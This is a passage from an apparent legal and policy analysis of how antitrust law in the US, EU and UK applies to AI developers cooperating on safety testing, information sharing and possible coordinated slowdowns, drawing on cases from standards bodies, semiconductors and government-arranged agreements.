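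Each part of the design has weaknesses. A banned organization can set up a new company faster than officials can add it to a government list. Published criteria help honest buyers but also tell dishonest ones what to hide, so a provider may need to keep its detection methods private. Rivals can also coordinate through a neutral screening firm. In October 2025 a federal judge let claims proceed against two sugar producers and the information broker that allegedly helped them coordinate prices, according to A&O Shearman's *Minnesota Court Grants in Part and Denies in Part Motion to Dismiss*. A screening firm would create the same problem if it told each cloud provider what the others had decided.

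Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, offer a somewhat encouraging example. Since 2009, a consortium of them has published a common protocol for screening both customers and the DNA sequences they order. The protocol has not led to a well-known antitrust case, though that doesn't prove a court would approve every part of it.

### Meeting rules and how they fail

Companies that exchange information usually have to meet, and their lawyers tend to impose the same few rules.

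The first safeguard is a written agenda. It keeps a discussion of jailbreaks from drifting into launch plans and gives enforcers a record of the meeting's purpose. It doesn't cover dinner afterwards or a group chat that continues for months, and an item called "other business" makes it easy to drift. It is better to end the meeting when the agenda is finished and to keep later messages in a channel that the lawyers can read.

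A lawyer in the room can catch improper disclosures only if they understand the discussion. One without technical knowledge might take "We'll need another 30,000 accelerators before we can test that" for an engineering detail and miss that it reveals to rivals how much computing capacity the speaker's company lacks. Someone with technical knowledge should attend with the lawyer. The companies also shouldn't assume that a lawyer's presence makes the discussion privileged, because conversations between rivals usually aren't.

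Legal review can also cause delay. *Just Security* argues that when it is slow, busy researchers are deterred from asking to contact other companies. If every warning needs approval, an engineer who finds a serious vulnerability at night will have to wait for a lawyer before warning anyone. Counsel should instead approve a standard form in advance, with spaces for the flaw, the evidence and the fix, but none for dates or customers. An engineer could then send the form immediately and tell the lawyers in the morning.

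When there are only four companies, aggregated data can reveal what each one is doing. Suppose an accountant adds up their purchases of AI accelerators and reports a total of 900,000. A developer that bought 300,000 knows that the other three bought 600,000. If the press has already reported 250,000 for one and 200,000 for another, the developer can work out that the last one bought 150,000. A monthly total is worse, because each company can watch it change. For a group this small, the accountant should normally report only whether everyone met a limit.

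An outside reviewer can receive what the companies may not show one another, such as raw test results and unreleased models. But the reviewer then knows all four schedules, and even a casual "you're not the last one to finish" reveals something about another developer's timing, which the arrangement was meant to protect. The reviewer also depends on the companies for work and may be reluctant to report a breach. The contract should forbid the reviewer to pass on anything about one developer's timing, and should let the reviewer go to an agency without asking the companies first.

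Even with these rules, it matters who attends, as the SRAM makers' technical meetings showed. A developer can remove much of the danger by sending only its security staff and keeping them out of decisions on prices and release dates.

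## Standards bodies, research ventures and advance clearance

Good meeting rules make a violation less likely, but they don't reduce what a company owes if a court finds one. Congress has reduced the damages for research ventures and standards bodies, and the enforcement agencies will sometimes tell companies in advance whether they plan to sue. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is probably true of testing and research, but none of these routes helps much with a joint pause.

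### What a research venture gets

The main American protection is the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. The original 1984 act covered only research. Congress added joint production in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004.

Courts automatically judge companies in a joint research venture under the rule of reason, in both federal and state cases. This also removes most of the criminal risk, since prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for per se offenses.

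If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. If a notified venture of four developers cost customers $500 million three years before the judgment, the developers would owe about $562 million at 4% interest, instead of $1.5 billion in triple damages. One company might still have to pay the full amount, because the act doesn't limit each member's damages to those from its own sales, as ACPERA does for a leniency applicant.

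The notice is short and needs no approval. It names the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives. The agencies publish the names and a general description, and keep the rest confidential. The damages limit covers only conduct within the scope of the notice, and only lawsuits filed after it takes effect.

Joint safety testing fits the act well because the definition of a venture includes experiments, systematic study and the exchange of research information. A March 2026 article in Lawfare suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models because they feared scrutiny from regulators. Testing unreleased models through a notified venture would carry less legal risk.

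However, the notice process requires a written agreement. Just Security argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving AI security work, so the process will generally not be available. A standing agreement, like the one Frontier Model Forum members signed in March 2025, would solve part of this problem if someone filed the notice on time.

### Why a joint pause falls outside the act

Congress excluded a list of activities from the definition of a joint venture. Three of the exclusions cover the main ways to slow down:

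- **Pausing training.** The act doesn't protect an agreement that restricts members' other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably required to stop someone from misusing proprietary information.
- **Delaying a release.** It doesn't protect restrictions on how members market or provide their own products and services. The exceptions concern only the venture's own output and intellectual property.
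- **Capping output.** It doesn't protect restrictions on what members produce outside the venture.

None of the exceptions mentions safety. A more flexible clause elsewhere in the list permits restrictions the venture reasonably needs for its purpose, but it is expressly subject to these three exclusions.

The developers could argue that the pause is part of the venture's own research, because they are pausing their models to test them. That argument would be plausible if they were training one model together, but it is much weaker when each developer is training its own model to sell in competition with the others.

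The exclusion leaves a pause subject to ordinary antitrust law, with treble damages and possibly the per se rule, but does not itself make the pause illegal. Because Congress excluded activities rather than whole ventures, a joint laboratory's testing should stay protected even if its members also sign an unprotected pause clause.

### SEMATECH and its members' other research

Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Micron, used the act for SEMATECH, a venture they founded in 1987 to catch up with Japanese chipmakers. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year until the mid-1990s, and the members matched it. The members considered making chips together but settled on improving manufacturing equipment and methods, which each then used to make its own competing chips.

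*High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, 1996) estimated that SEMATECH's members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, and took this as a sign that the companies were duplicating less work. A plaintiff could call the same cut a loss of competition in research. AI developers that fund a joint safety laboratory should therefore keep their own safety teams, which could also check the laboratory's work.

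Members also remained free to leave, as Micron did in 1992. That freedom helps to show that a venture isn't holding its members back.

### How companies capture a standards body

Memory makers set their technical standards through JEDEC, an industry body that publishes specifications for DDR memory and HBM. These standards are a large part of why a buyer can replace a Samsung chip with a Micron one.

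Companies that write a standard can also use it to keep a rival out. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association publishes and many state and local governments adopt as law. Builders had long protected wiring with steel pipe. In 1980 the association was about to approve plastic pipe, which was cheaper to install, and steel makers said it gave off toxic fumes in a fire.

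The steel companies and their allies could have relied on that argument, but they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube's recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that didn't sell electrical products. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court upheld its liability because the company had packed the meeting with people who shared its economic interest.

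*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows that two volunteers can use a standards body to harm a competitor. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. An executive at its dominant rival was vice chairman of the Society's boiler subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking the Society whether a delay complied with its safety code. The Society passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted an unfavorable reply. The rival's salespeople then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

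The Society's leaders hadn't known about the plan and gained nothing from it. The Supreme Court held the Society liable for treble damages anyway, because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it. An AI safety body would run the same risk if a developer's employee could use the body's letterhead to say whether a competitor's model met its standard.

In *Allied Tube*, the Court said that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and fair procedures. An open procedure lets affected companies take part, so a new developer can object to a test that only the largest companies can afford. A balanced one gives customers, independent scientists and other interested groups enough votes that no single industry controls the result. If four frontier developers wrote a standard alone, the procedure would be neither open nor balanced.

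Voluntary use also helps, because a developer that thinks a test is useless can skip it and explain why to its customers. But a nominally voluntary standard can be compulsory in practice. Few builders could ignore the electrical code once inspectors and insurers relied on it, and an AI standard would also become hard to avoid if cloud companies refused to host models without a certificate.

### Who stays exposed under the 2004 amendment

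In 2004 Congress made the work of standards bodies subject to the rule of reason and limited their liability to actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they file a notice. A body qualifies only if its procedures provide openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The protection covers interpreting a standard, so the engineers' society in *Hydrolevel* could have owed a third as much under today's law. It does not cover dividing markets or setting prices.

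The amendment doesn't extend this protection to participating companies. If a court finds a violation, a company that participated directly and was likely to benefit still faces treble damages. For example, if an AI standards body had filed its notice and two developers rigged a committee vote to exclude a competitor, the body would owe the competitor actual damages, while the developers would owe three times the loss.

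It makes sense to leave the risk with the companies, since they have more reason than the standards body to abuse the process. But a developer shouldn't assume that joining a well-run body protects it. One antitrust expert quoted in a November 2026 U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel thought a standards body might handle AI safety without any change in the law. That could work for common tests, provided the developers don't control the votes.

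### What Rambus did at JEDEC

Rambus, a company that designs and licenses memory technology, attended JEDEC meetings in the early 1990s while members were writing standards for a new kind of DRAM. It left in 1996 and later demanded royalties from the memory makers, claiming that its patents covered features in those standards. It had not told the other members about the relevant patent applications, some of which it had amended to cover the technology under discussion.

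The FTC ruled in 2006 that Rambus had illegally obtained a monopoly by deceiving JEDEC about its patents, and later capped its royalties. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 2008. It held that the FTC hadn't shown that JEDEC would have chosen a different technology if it had known about the patents. If JEDEC would only have negotiated a lower price, the court reasoned, the deception didn't harm competition. The judges also doubted that JEDEC's rules had clearly required Rambus to disclose as much as the FTC claimed.

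In 2009 the European Commission instead accepted a promise from Rambus to cap its royalties for five years and to charge nothing for the standards written while Rambus was a member.

A safety standard could create the same trouble if it requires a particular method for blocking dangerous requests and one developer owns a patent on that method. The standards body should state in writing what members must disclose before a vote and on what terms they must license their patents. The 2004 protection covers the body's patent policy.

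The memory makers were victims at JEDEC, but their own conduct also came into question. The FTC judge in the Rambus case quoted Kathy Radford's e-mail about raising DDR prices. Rambus also sued several makers, alleging that they had conspired to keep its type of DRAM out of the market, but a California jury found for Micron and Hynix in 2011.

### Asking the Justice Department first

A company can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division to review a plan before carrying it out. The Division replies with a business review letter, which usually states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. It issued more than 150 such letters between 1991 and 2021, then stopped. On July 8, 2026, it announced that it would start again, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026).

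Answers generally took three to six months, and the firm warns that staff shortages may now slow them. The Justice Department's *What Is A Business Review?* sets a faster target of 60 to 90 days for joint ventures and information exchanges, if the companies submit a long list of documents with their request. For a joint venture, the list includes each participant's business plans from the previous two years for any product the venture will offer. It also includes documents that discuss whether the venture is legal, so the companies' lawyers would need to consider privilege carefully.

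The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010) makes the request public along with the reply. The supporting documents normally become public within 30 days, unless the company shows good cause for a delay. A company may withdraw its request, but the Division can keep the documents and use them. Developers already facing the *Buist* subscribers would be right to hesitate before submitting a detailed plan for cooperation.

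A business review letter from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division covers only proposed conduct and only the companies that joined the request, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind couldn't use one to clear the joint work that Lehane confirmed in September. The letter doesn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, and the Division may later change its position. The Division has never brought a criminal case against a company that made full disclosure and received a favorable letter, but ordinary safety cooperation carries little criminal risk anyway.

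### A letter that lasted 39 years

In 1987 the Division wrote to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a new firm that planned to advise investors on how to vote their shares. ISS had said it would advise only on corporate governance and would not discuss the companies' operations or business activities. On that basis, the Division had no current intention of trying to stop the firm.

The Division withdrew the letter on August 5, 2026. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) gives the Division's reasons. ISS had begun selling consulting services to companies, which the Division said conflicted with the original description. The industry had also become highly concentrated, with ISS and one competitor allegedly controlling more than 90% of it.

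Politics may also have played a part, since a December 2025 executive order had directed several federal agencies to investigate the industry. A letter about AI safety could be vulnerable in the same ways. If a group told the Division that it would exchange only jailbreaks and later began to discuss when to release models, the letter would no longer cover the group's conduct. A new administration might also see the same facts differently.

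A 2020 letter is a more encouraging precedent. During the pandemic, the Division told six drug companies, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, that it did not intend to challenge their plan to exchange information about manufacturing capacity for antibody treatments. Capacity is sensitive information, but the companies were trying to increase supply. Developers that asked to exchange information about computing capacity so that they could slow down would be trying to reduce supply.

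### Asking the FTC first

The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. According to the FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition's Health Care Division*, requests are free to file, and an answer typically takes at least several months. The five-member Commission can answer novel or important questions itself, but staff write most opinions. Only nine of the more than 100 health care opinions since 1982 came from the Commission.

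The Commission promises not to act against a company that relied on its opinion in good faith, disclosed everything relevant, and stopped the conduct once the Commission withdrew the opinion. In a staff opinion, staff state only whether they would recommend action, and the Commission makes no such promise. Neither kind of opinion binds a court or a private plaintiff.

The FTC's advisory opinion process works best when the facts are clear and the answer doesn't depend on market power. For frontier AI developers, the answer probably would depend on market power, although the FTC could still say whether a plan looks illegal per se. Asking about conduct that has already started can lead to an investigation instead of an opinion. The FTC may also refuse to let a company withdraw a request merely to avoid an unfavorable answer.

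Developers that seek advance clearance might meet skepticism. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (2026). Even so, several of the Chamber's experts recommended letters or opinions, and one asked for "prompt (!) responses", which matter when a company needs to send a warning within days.

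### The guidelines that disappeared

For 24 years, companies also had general guidelines from the two agencies on collaboration among competitors. These included a safe harbor for most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, and another for some research ventures if at least three independent rivals could do similar research.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Mondaq, they said the document no longer gave reliable guidance, and it did not cover AI, algorithmic pricing or data sharing. They told companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead, which American Action Forum noted was difficult for businesses without antitrust expertise.

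Ferguson said that the previous administration had withdrawn the guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment". In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance should cover, and Pillsbury (2026) reported that they had extended the comment deadline to May 21. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November.

Losing the 20% safe harbor matters less to the leading developers than to smaller ones, because four frontier companies together would have far exceeded the limit. ICLE, a law and economics research center, wants the agencies to restore that safe harbor and add a 25% one for research, modeled on European law. It also wants favorable treatment for safety standards that are open and nondiscriminatory. Only this last proposal would help large developers much.

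### Europe's four conditions

Companies in the EU have to judge for themselves whether Article 101(3) protects their agreement. They must show that it produces a benefit, gives consumers a fair share of that benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves enough competition in place. A general slowdown would be hard to justify under the last condition if every frontier developer joined, because a large benefit can't make up for the loss of nearly all competition.

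The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add a softer route for sustainability standards. Such a standard is unlikely to cause concern if:

- the process is transparent and open to all interested competitors;
- nobody has to join, and members can adopt stricter standards;
- members exchange only the sensitive information they need;
- outsiders have fair access to the result;
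- the standard doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or its members have no more than 20% of the market.

A common minimum test for dangerous capabilities could meet these conditions fairly easily. A fixed release delay probably couldn't, because the largest developers would exceed 20% and customers would wait longer for a better product. It isn't clear whether AI safety counts as sustainability, although the guidelines define the term broadly and include human rights and resilient infrastructure.

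Europe also has a research exemption for competitors with up to 25% of the market. Like the American act, it doesn't protect an agreement that stops members from doing their own unrelated research. The European Commission can issue an informal guidance letter on a novel question, but companies have no right to one.

### Britain's climate guidance as a model

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, normally requires that the customers who bear the cost of an agreement also receive enough of its benefits. Its October 2023 guidance on green agreements relaxes this rule for agreements that fight climate change, so benefits to everyone else count too.

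Suppose a safety agreement costs ten million British subscribers £20 each, or £200 million in total, and the reduction in danger is worth £5 to each of Britain's roughly 69 million people. Under the ordinary approach, only the subscribers' £50 million benefit counts, so the agreement fails. Under the climate approach, the full £345 million counts, so the agreement could pass. Preventing a pandemic is like preventing climate change in that most of the people who benefit never bought the product.

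The comparison is limited because economists have spent decades estimating the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a comparable figure for delaying an AI model by two months. If developers could estimate the risk themselves, they could justify almost any delay. A British rule for AI safety would need an independent body to estimate the risk, and should also require the developers to show that they couldn't get the same benefit while restricting competition less.

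The more useful part of the British model may be that companies can bring a draft agreement to the regulator and get informal advice, as the Fairtrade Foundation did in 2023 for a plan involving supermarkets. The regulator says it won't fine companies that followed its advice and didn't withhold relevant information. Customers can still sue, but a similar service would help developers that want to agree on tests, even if safety benefits got no special treatment.

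| Route | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US research venture | Rule of reason for joint testing and research; actual damages after notice | Pauses, release delays and limits on members' other research |
| US standards body | Rule of reason for the body's standards work; actual damages after notice | Participating companies that stand to benefit, which still face treble damages |
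| Justice Department business review letter | The Division's current intentions toward a proposed plan | Private and state suits, conduct already under way, later changes of mind |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC's or its staff's intentions; protection for good-faith reliance on a Commission opinion | Private and state suits, and most questions that depend on market power |
| US collaboration guidelines | Nothing since December 2024 | Everything the replacement might address |
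| EU Article 101(3) and 2023 guidelines | Agreements that meet all four conditions, and some open sustainability standards | Whether AI safety counts as sustainability; slowdowns that remove most competition |
| British green agreements guidance | Benefits to the whole population for climate agreements; informal advice | AI safety, and private suits |

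## Agreements that governments request, approve or order

An agency letter describes only what one agency plans to do, so it can't stop a customer from suing. Developers that want firmer protection for a pause need more from the government, and the legal effect depends on whether the government requests, approves or orders the agreement.

| What the government does | Effect on antitrust liability | An example from AI |
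|---|---|---|
| Encourages companies to cooperate | None by itself | An official asks all the developers to hold back their strongest hacking models |
| Exempts the cooperation by statute | Protection within the statute's terms | The Schiff–Banks bill, if Congress passed it |
| Compels each company to act | Obeying is not an agreement | Export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026 |
| Receives a joint request | Asking is protected, but acting together in the meantime is not | The staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" |

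### Encouragement is not permission

In 1935, small refiners in the American Midwest had little room to store gasoline and sold their surplus for whatever they could get, which pulled prices down for everyone. The large oil companies each picked "dancing partners" among these refiners and bought their surplus to keep it off the market. A 1933 recovery law had let industries adopt codes of conduct with the president's approval. The Supreme Court struck it down in May 1935, but the companies kept buying into 1936.

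In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the companies argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and wanted prices to rise. The Supreme Court answered that it made no difference if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had specified one way to obtain immunity and the companies hadn't used it.

Steelmakers later ran a similar risk. From 1968 the State Department persuaded Japanese and European producers to promise, by letter, to limit their exports to the United States. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, sued, and in 1973 a federal judge declared that the executive branch had no power to exempt these arrangements from antitrust law. An appeals court set the declaration aside because Consumers Union had dropped its antitrust claims. Congress gave the steelmakers retroactive immunity in the Trade Act of 1974, after they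 had relied for years on officials who couldn't grant it.

The same rule applies to requests about AI. According to Just Security, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because the government asked it to. One company can grant such a request without any agreement with its rivals. But if an official asks four developers on a conference call to delay a release until spring, and each says yes while the others listen, they have probably made an agreement, and the official's presence gives them no antitrust immunity. Separate calls would be safer, unless the official tells each developer that the other three have already accepted.

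Official encouragement still has some value. The Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute companies for doing what another part of the government had asked, and the request would help show that they had no criminal intent. But the request wouldn't stop subscribers from suing for treble damages.

### When Congress exempts an industry

Congress has exempted farm cooperatives, much of the insurance business and the pooled sale of television rights by sports leagues from antitrust law. Courts read these exemptions narrowly, and enforcers tend to be wary of them. In a speech about airlines, Kallay (2025), a senior Justice Department antitrust official, discussed antitrust immunities and "the enormous effect that government intervention and regulation can have" on competition.

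Defendants sometimes argue that Congress implicitly repealed antitrust law for their industry by putting a regulator in charge, which lawyers call **implied repeal**. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused banks of colluding over sales of newly listed shares. The Supreme Court ended the case because the Securities and Exchange Commission had power over that conduct and actively used it, and an antitrust jury might have punished something the Commission allowed.

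*National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981) reached the opposite result. An insurer had refused to deal with a hospital because its owners built it without asking local health planners. Congress had encouraged that kind of planning, but no regulator had ordered the insurer to refuse, so the Court held that antitrust law still applied to the refusal.

Frontier AI is much closer to the hospital case. No federal agency supervises model releases as the Commission supervises share sales, and the 2026 executive order on pre-release testing asks for cooperation without requiring it. If a developer joined its rivals in giving the government longer access, it could argue only that it was acting in the spirit of the order.

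### Supervised agreements under the Defense Production Act

Existing law already contains something like the waiver that Amodei asked for in September. The Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950, gives the president various powers over industry for national defense. Section 708 lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" under government supervision, in these steps:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure.
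2. A delegated official consults the attorney general and the FTC chair, and needs the attorney general's approval before inviting companies to talk.
3. Officials announce the meetings, chair them and keep a full transcript. Justice Department and FTC staff can attend.
4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find, in writing, that a less anticompetitive agreement, or no agreement at all, could not reasonably achieve the purpose.
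5. The agreement lasts up to five years unless officials renew it, and the government can end or change it sooner.

A company that follows the rules has a defense to civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws. The defense covers the talks as well as the final agreement. The company must show that it acted within the agreement, and the government must have actively supervised its actions. The defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

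During the pandemic, medical suppliers first relied on a fast business review letter. President Trump delegated the section 708 power for the pandemic in March 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement on critical medical supplies took effect that August. Its first detailed plan, for protective equipment, came months later. That pace was reasonable for rebuilding supply chains but much too slow for a warning about a dangerous model.

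Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is still in force. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the expiry clause exempts section 708. The Department of Energy used section 708 in 2025 to organize a consortium of nuclear fuel companies.

The government might be able to use this law for AI. A finding that AI-driven hacking threatens critical infrastructure seems easy to justify. The attorney general's finding would be harder to justify, at least for a long pause, because individual testing or a shorter delay might be enough. Past agreements have mostly aimed to produce or deliver more of something, and nobody has tried to use one to hold back a whole industry's products. The text doesn't rule that out, but a court would look closely at such an agreement.

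The main obstacle is political, because the section works only if the administration wants the agreement. But for developers that mostly want to talk, the section is a better fit than its reputation as a wartime law suggests.

Britain has a quicker method. A minister can exclude a category of agreements from the ban on anticompetitive agreements for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In 2020 ministers did this for grocers, health care providers, dairy producers and Isle of Wight ferry operators.

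### Protection from a state

In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to stop states from regulating. Private companies can share this state action immunity only if the state clearly intends to replace competition and actively supervises what the companies do.

North Carolina's dental board failed the second condition in 2015. Practicing dentists dominated the board, and no neutral state official had reviewed its decision to tell people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. A California AI safety commission that was run by frontier developers and could order release delays would have the same weakness.

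### Asking the government together

The **Noerr-Pennington doctrine**, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects rivals from antitrust liability when they lobby together, even for a law that would hurt other competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads ran a publicity campaign against truckers, partly through front groups. In *Pennington* (1965), a union and the large coal companies asked the Labor Secretary for a higher minimum wage that smaller mines would struggle to pay.

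The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" therefore took little antitrust risk. The companies could also draft a bill together and send one lobbyist to present it.

The protection for trying to influence a government ends when companies use a restraint of trade as leverage. The Washington lawyers who boycotted new cases were trying to influence a government, but the Supreme Court refused to protect them because the boycott itself was the restraint that produced the higher pay. Four developers that jointly withheld their next models until Congress passed a safety law would have the same problem, even if the law were a good one.

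A request to the government that is protected from antitrust liability can still be used as evidence. In *Pennington* the Court let trial judges admit lobbying evidence if it reasonably helps to show the purpose of some other conduct. The *Buist* subscribers can't win damages for the developers' request for a waiver, but a judge might let a jury hear about it. Companies that lobby together should discuss only what the law ought to say, not what they will do until it passes.

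### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

Memory makers have worked under an agreement that governments arranged. By 1985 Japanese companies dominated DRAM, prices had collapsed and Intel was leaving the business. Micron asked the American government for dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold below their fair value. That request was lawful petitioning, even though it targeted Micron's rivals.

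The two governments signed the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement in September 1986. The United States suspended its dumping case on newer DRAM chips. In return, each Japanese maker promised not to sell them in America below a floor price that the Commerce Department calculated every quarter from that maker's costs. For a chip that cost $2.00 to make, the floor would have been about $2.38, because American dumping law added at least 10% for overheads and then 8% for profit. A more efficient maker got a lower floor, so prices could still differ.

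Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries, since buyers could otherwise get cheap chips there. Its trade ministry, MITI, issued production forecasts and pressed chipmakers to cut output. The Reagan administration nevertheless imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods in April 1987, complaining that Japan had not kept its promises.

MITI's guidance wasn't legally binding, but the chipmakers had good reasons to follow it. After Europe complained, an international trade panel found in 1988 that the guidance and monitoring worked so much like an order that they counted as a government measure that illegally restricted exports. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, however, the same informal pressure doesn't give companies antitrust immunity.

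DRAM prices normally fell steeply every year, but in 1988 they rose, and computer makers struggled to get enough memory. Apple raised some of its prices that September. The agreement probably made the shortage worse by discouraging production just before demand took off, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of booming demand and DRAM makers' switch to a new generation of chips.

The Japanese makers, whom the agreement was supposed to restrain, earned very high profits. Texas Instruments and Micron gained too, since they were almost the only American companies still selling DRAM on the open market. Samsung was not subject to a price floor and used the high prices to fund its expansion. Buyers paid the higher prices. Some American chip and computer companies planned a joint memory maker, US Memories, but dropped the idea in January 1990 after prices had fallen. A new agreement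 in 1991 abandoned the price floors.

An AI slowdown run by governments could have the same result. The largest developers would spend less on training while subscribers kept paying for existing models, and a company outside the arrangement could do what Samsung did. The slowdown could still be worthwhile, because preventing a disaster could be worth far more than the developers' extra profit. But officials would need to monitor prices and margins as well as safety.

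The legal form is also useful because each Japanese maker made its promise to the Commerce Department under trade law, and the makers did not need to promise one another anything. The production cuts were harder to fit into that form. Companies sometimes defend themselves in American courts by pointing to a foreign government's orders. Chinese vitamin C makers did so after admitting that they had coordinated export prices. They lost about $147 million at trial in 2013 and did not win a final dismissal until 2021. If Beijing instructed a Chinese AI developer to join an international pause, the developer might face a similarly long legal fight.

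### California's emissions deal

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California on a plan to cut their cars' emissions faster than the Trump administration intended to require. About a month later the Justice Department wrote to ask them whether they had also made an agreement among themselves. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action.

John Elias, a career official in the department, later told Congress that its leaders had ordered the investigation the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The investigation still raised a real legal question. If each carmaker made its own promise to California, there might have been no agreement between rivals. But if the four had first agreed that none would accept tighter limits than the others, they would have had a problem much like the one the diesel makers had over their AdBlue tanks.

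In August 2020 the carmakers, joined by Volvo, signed separate contracts with California. AI developers could do the same, each signing its own testing contract with a government agency. Antitrust risk would rise if each contract took effect only once all the rivals had signed, because each company would then be trading its promise for the others' promises. The inquiry into the carmakers also shows that a deal with one government may provoke another, so developers that sign with California can expect questions from Washington.

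### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

Federal officials were already uneasy in April, when three developers began working together against model copying. Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). He said the division talked about this every day.

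The companies' request had at least two versions. According to Huamani, Amodei asked the government in September to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360 described AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The waiver would protect meetings, while the exemption would let developers agree to withhold products. Some opponents objected to the exemption, which is much easier to attack.

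FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, didn't name Anthropic and noted that the president would set AI policy.

Regulation costs small companies proportionally more than large ones, and an antitrust exemption would let the large ones compete less with each other. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a company asking for both wants to protect its position, but a company honestly afraid of its own technology might also ask for both. A better test is which request the company would give up if it could have only one. A developer that cares mainly about safety should be content with a binding rule and no exemption, since everyone would then have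 to slow down anyway.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would consent to an exemption for three or four of the most powerful companies in history. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the executives' pitch "just lunacy" and said that if they were about to destroy the world, they should stop (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). Telling them to stop doesn't address the companies' point that none of them can realistically stop alone. But it is fair to ask why each company hasn't done more on its own.

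The administration's "moat-digging" charge was much the same complaint (a "moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out). Lina Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, also expressed doubts. She said in October that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" and called on Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

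Some lawmakers had instead supported an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption had run into trouble by September. The separate bill from Senators Schiff and Banks has a House version, for which AIP lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors.

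Its sponsors present it mainly as a measure against model copying. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office describes the problem as uncertainty that discourages developers from sharing threat assessments, testing and safeguards. But a second clause in the text before the U.S. Senate goes much further, letting companies agree to delay or otherwise limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce listed risks. Those risks include help with biological weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself dangerously.

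Compared with section 708, the bill asks for very little supervision of a delay.

| Question | Section 708 | Schiff–Banks bill, for delays |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | The government | The companies |
| What must officials do first? | Make findings and approve the agreement | Receive a written notice |
| Who watches the meetings? | Officials, with a transcript | Nobody in particular |
| Is there a time limit? | Five years, renewable | None |
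| What does the public see? | The attorney general's published finding | Nothing from the notice, which stays confidential |
| Who has to prove the defense? | Mainly the company | The company |

The bill has safeguards. The companies must describe the specific risk and the limits they plan before they act, and the "insubstantial part" test applies to delays too. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a delay that violates antitrust law if the companies can't prove their purpose, or if the delay would probably increase AI risks overall.

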